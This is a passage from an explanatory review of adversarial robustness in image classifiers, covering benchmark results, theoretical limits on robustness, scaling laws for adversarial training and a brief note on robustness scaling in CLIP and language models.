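| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best on RobustBench | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared 186 RobustBench models with ordinary ones. The robust accuracy may be too high. The network that achieved it uses *MeanSparse* (2024), a method that modifies a network after adversarial training and raised the ImageNet record from 59.56%. On CIFAR-10, the same method scored 75.28% under the benchmark's standard attack but 73.10% under a stronger one. A similar drop on ImageNet would erase most of the gain over the previous record.

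But RobustBench may be missing a better ImageNet network. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports that a giant network adversarially trained on DataComp-1B, a web-scale image collection, beat the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 percentage points. If that record was the same 59.56%, the new network reached about 71%.

### Outside the trained budget

A network that is robust in one norm can be fragile in another. L-infinity training that lets each colour value change by up to 8/255 covers every L2 change of length 0.031 or less, but the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which is 16 times as long. An attacker with that budget can change a single colour value by half of its range, far more than the network encounters in L-infinity training.

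Stalder and colleagues trained a small CIFAR-10 network with a fast form of adversarial training. The network withstood most of their attacks fairly well but kept only 20.9% accuracy against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for changes with a small L2 length. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that on some simple data, robustness to one kind of change conflicts with robustness to another. The robust MNIST network that Gilmer and colleagues fooled by changing only the background had a similar limit.

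Robustness to one kind of change carries over to other kinds to some extent. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained networks against L-infinity changes. They found that replacing the first layers with small convolutional ones improved robustness to L1 and L2 changes, which the networks had never trained on. (The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes.) The data and the loss don't require this improvement, so the architecture must favour some solutions over others. This fits the view that a network's implicit bias determines the behaviour that the training objective leaves open. The result also weakens any claim that adversarial training simply moves the learned boundary to the true one.

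### Robust learning can need more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two normally distributed classes. An input with label $y = \pm 1$ is

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g$$

where $\theta$ is a fixed list of $d$ numbers with length $\sqrt{d}$ and $g$ is standard normal noise. A natural way to learn $\theta$ from $n$ examples is to average $y_i x_i$, which gives weights $w$ equal to $\theta$ plus noise of standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ per coordinate.

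The noise in the weights mostly cancels out in the scores of ordinary inputs. But an attacker with an L-infinity budget of $\epsilon$ can lower the score by $\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$, and the noise makes this sum larger. Suppose there are 3,072 inputs, every entry of $\theta$ is 1 or −1, $\sigma^2$ is 20 and the budget is 0.5:

| Training examples | Error on ordinary inputs | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
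| 1 | 0.4% | about 99% |
| 10 | almost 0% | about 2% |
| Unlimited | almost 0% | almost 0% |

Schmidt and colleagues proved that if $\sigma$ grows in proportion to $d^{1/4}$, one example is enough for high accuracy in any number of dimensions, but the number needed for robustness grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}$, whatever the learning method. This result depends on the data. They also showed that when input values are all either 1 or −1, like a picture in pure black and white, rounding each value before applying a linear classifier removes the need for extra examples.

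CIFAR-10 results support the idea that robustness needs more data. RobustBench lists two networks from *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024). The one trained without synthetic images reached 57.09% robust accuracy, while the other, which was slightly shallower but trained on 20 million extra synthetic images, reached 67.73%.

However, a shortage of data doesn't explain why ordinary networks are fragile. Kindermans and Staats trained a network on 66 million drawings, and it was still fragile. More data seems to help mainly when the network is also trained for robustness. The synthetic images also complicate the argument, because a generator trained only on the CIFAR-10 photographs can't add information about the classes beyond what those photographs and its own design provide. Part of the benefit may come from presenting the same information in a form that the classifier can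 use.

### Is lower accuracy the price of robustness?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes data on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The first input, $x_1$, equals the label $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the other $d$ inputs is normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

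Each of these weak inputs carries almost no information about the label, but with 3,072 of them and $\eta = 0.054$, the sign of their average matches the label about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every input by $2\eta$, or about 0.11, can shift the weak inputs' means from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, which gives them the same distribution as the weak inputs of the other class.

After this attack, an input from class $y$ differs from an ordinary input of class $-y$ only in how often $x_1$ equals $y$. The attacked inputs have $x_1 = y$ with probability $p$, and the ordinary ones with probability $1-p$. So any given input is at most $p/(1-p)$ times as likely to be an attacked member of class $y$ as an ordinary member of class $-y$. Whenever a classifier answers $y$ for such an input, it is right about the first and wrong about the second. Therefore

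$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p} \times \text{error rate on ordinary inputs}$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ is 95% accurate with or without the attack, so its robust accuracy equals the bound.

Accuracy and robustness conflict in this theorem because the robust input, $x_1$, sometimes disagrees with the label. If $x_1$ always matched the label, a classifier could rely on it alone and be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. The image classes that Yang and colleagues measured were well separated, so photographs may not meet the condition the theorem depends on.

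In practice, robust networks are less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. Bunzel compared each robust network with an ordinary network of the same architecture, or of a similar one when nobody had published a figure for the exact match (about half of the comparisons). The average gap was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Such a gap is what we would expect if ordinary networks get part of their accuracy from non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues argue.

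The loss of accuracy on clean photographs has shrunk, though. Madry and colleagues' network had 87% clean accuracy and 44% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the current best robust network reaches 94% and 74%. The early networks were evidently far from any real limit, so their results were a poor guide to how much the data force accuracy and robustness to conflict. Some conflict may remain, since the best ordinary network in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.5% on clean photographs.

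### How many parameters does a smooth fit need?

Bubeck and Sellke (2021) consider network size in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. They assume that the labels contain some random noise and that the network fits the $n$ training labels more closely than even a perfect rule could, given that noise. They measure smoothness by $L$, the most the output can change per unit of distance between inputs, with inputs scaled to a length of about 1.

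Concentration of measure keeps a smooth function's values at random inputs within about $L/\sqrt{d}$ of their average. Such a function has almost no room to follow the noise in the labels, and the probability that one fixed function does so shrinks roughly as $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ parameters offers roughly $e^p$ different functions to choose from. For any of them to succeed, $p$ has to be at least about $nd/L^2$, so

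$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

About $n$ parameters can be enough to fit $n$ labels, but a smooth fit needs about $nd$. These estimates leave out constants, logarithms and the dependence on how closely the network fits the noise.

For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs, $nd$ is about 154 million. If we count only the 216 directions that account for 95% of the variance, $nd$ falls to about 11 million. The ordinary network in the table above has roughly 36 million parameters, so it is too small by the first count and large enough by the second. The theorem gives only a minimum, so a network with enough parameters may still not learn a smooth function.

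Bartoldson and colleagues provide evidence that robust accuracy is currently limited more by data than by network size. They trained a network with 79 million parameters that reached a robust accuracy of 71.59%. The previous leader had 267 million parameters, took about the same amount of computation to train and reached 70.69%. The smaller network did better because it was trained on more images.

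### Robust classifiers that are too hard to find

There may also be no practical way to find a robust classifier, even when one exists and the data are sufficient to identify it. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints*, prove that for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, an algorithm with unlimited computing time can find one from a moderate number of examples. They then construct a task on which a simple linear classifier is accurate but fragile, and on which no efficient algorithm that learns from averages over the data, as most forms of gradient descent do, can learn a robust one.

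For example, suppose each input has one faint value that reveals the label and many strong values that contain the label in encrypted form. Any learner can pick up the faint value, but an attacker can easily reverse it. A classifier that decrypted the strong values would be robust, but finding the key could take an impossibly long time, no matter how many examples the learner has.

Nobody has shown that photographs are like this. People recognise them robustly, and adversarial training has made steady progress. We wouldn't expect either if a cat's robust features were as well hidden as an encrypted message. Still, the theorem means we can't assume that better training will find a robust classifier just because one exists.

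### A predicted ceiling of 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how far more computing power could take adversarial training. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, and fitted the loss under attack with formulas such as

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The other letters are constants, and $B$ and $E$ are larger when the synthetic images are less realistic. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but $E$ stays. Even with unlimited computation and perfectly realistic images, the fit predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%.

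Matching human performance would take an estimated $10^{30}$ or so arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 modern processors. The paper's own record-setting network took over $10^{21}$ operations.

They then asked whether people could do better. Three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked photographs that had fooled the record network. Assuming people would label all the other photographs correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Using the three people's answers and GPT-4's, the researchers judged that 727 of the images no longer fitted their original labels. In 39% of these, most of the three made the same mistake as the network, often because the image clearly showed an object of the wrong class.

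This qualifies the usual assumption that a change of 8/255 doesn't alter a photograph's correct label. Attacks on ordinary networks produce what looks like faint noise, but an attack on a very robust network needs a different kind of change, and sometimes produces a recognisable deer or dog. In those cases, the learned boundary seems to have moved close to the true one. The result supports the view that adversarial training makes networks stop relying on patterns people don't see, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that all adversarial perturbations exploit arbitrary artefacts of training.

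The match between the two 90% figures could still be a coincidence. One extrapolates far beyond any network yet trained, and the other rests on three people who knew the project. The photographs are also tiny, and by the researchers' figures people mislabelled more than a tenth of the same photographs before the attack, so not all of their errors come from the perturbations. The attack targeted the network, so the 90% doesn't measure people's accuracy against an attacker trying to fool them. When the researchers excluded the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rose only to 79.49%, while the estimate for people rose to 96.46%. Bad labels therefore explain some of the remaining gap but not most of it.

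### Has anything changed since?

As of July 2026, Bunzel had found no model on RobustBench newer than 2024. In June 2026, Stalder and colleagues reported a score slightly above the 2024 record. They add random noise to each image and then smooth it with an edge-preserving filter, during and after adversarial training. Their largest network scored 74.32% under the standard attack and 73.00% under a version that accounts for the randomness, with 90.12% accuracy on clean images. These results are about level with the 2024 record, but training took about 35% as much computation.

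The method helped smaller networks more. With 20 million synthetic images, it raised one network's accuracy from 64.40% to 73.08%, or to 70.9% under the attack that allows for randomness. Stalder and colleagues suggest that large networks may already learn to do similar filtering. If so, adversarial training partly teaches networks to ignore fine detail, which again supports the non-robust features explanation. The researchers also suspect that the filter hides some gradients from attackers, though accuracy still improved under an attack they designed to get around it.

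These results don't establish whether general-purpose models become robust simply by getting larger. Results for CLIP suggest that broad training on images and text isn't enough to make a model robust. Salvatore and colleagues report that a photograph of a cat typically scores about 0.3 when matched with "an image of a cat", while random static scores about 0.25. Using gradient search, they raised the score of static above 0.6 for similar descriptions, though the image still looked like static.

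*Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe et al., 2024) found that larger language models were hardly more robust than smaller ones without an explicit defence, but gained much more from adversarial training. Together with the ImageNet results from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, this suggests that size helps when the training objective rewards robustness and does little otherwise, though neither study covers the largest models of 2026. This is evidence against lack of capacity as the basic cause of adversarial examples, and for explanations based on what ordinary training rewards.
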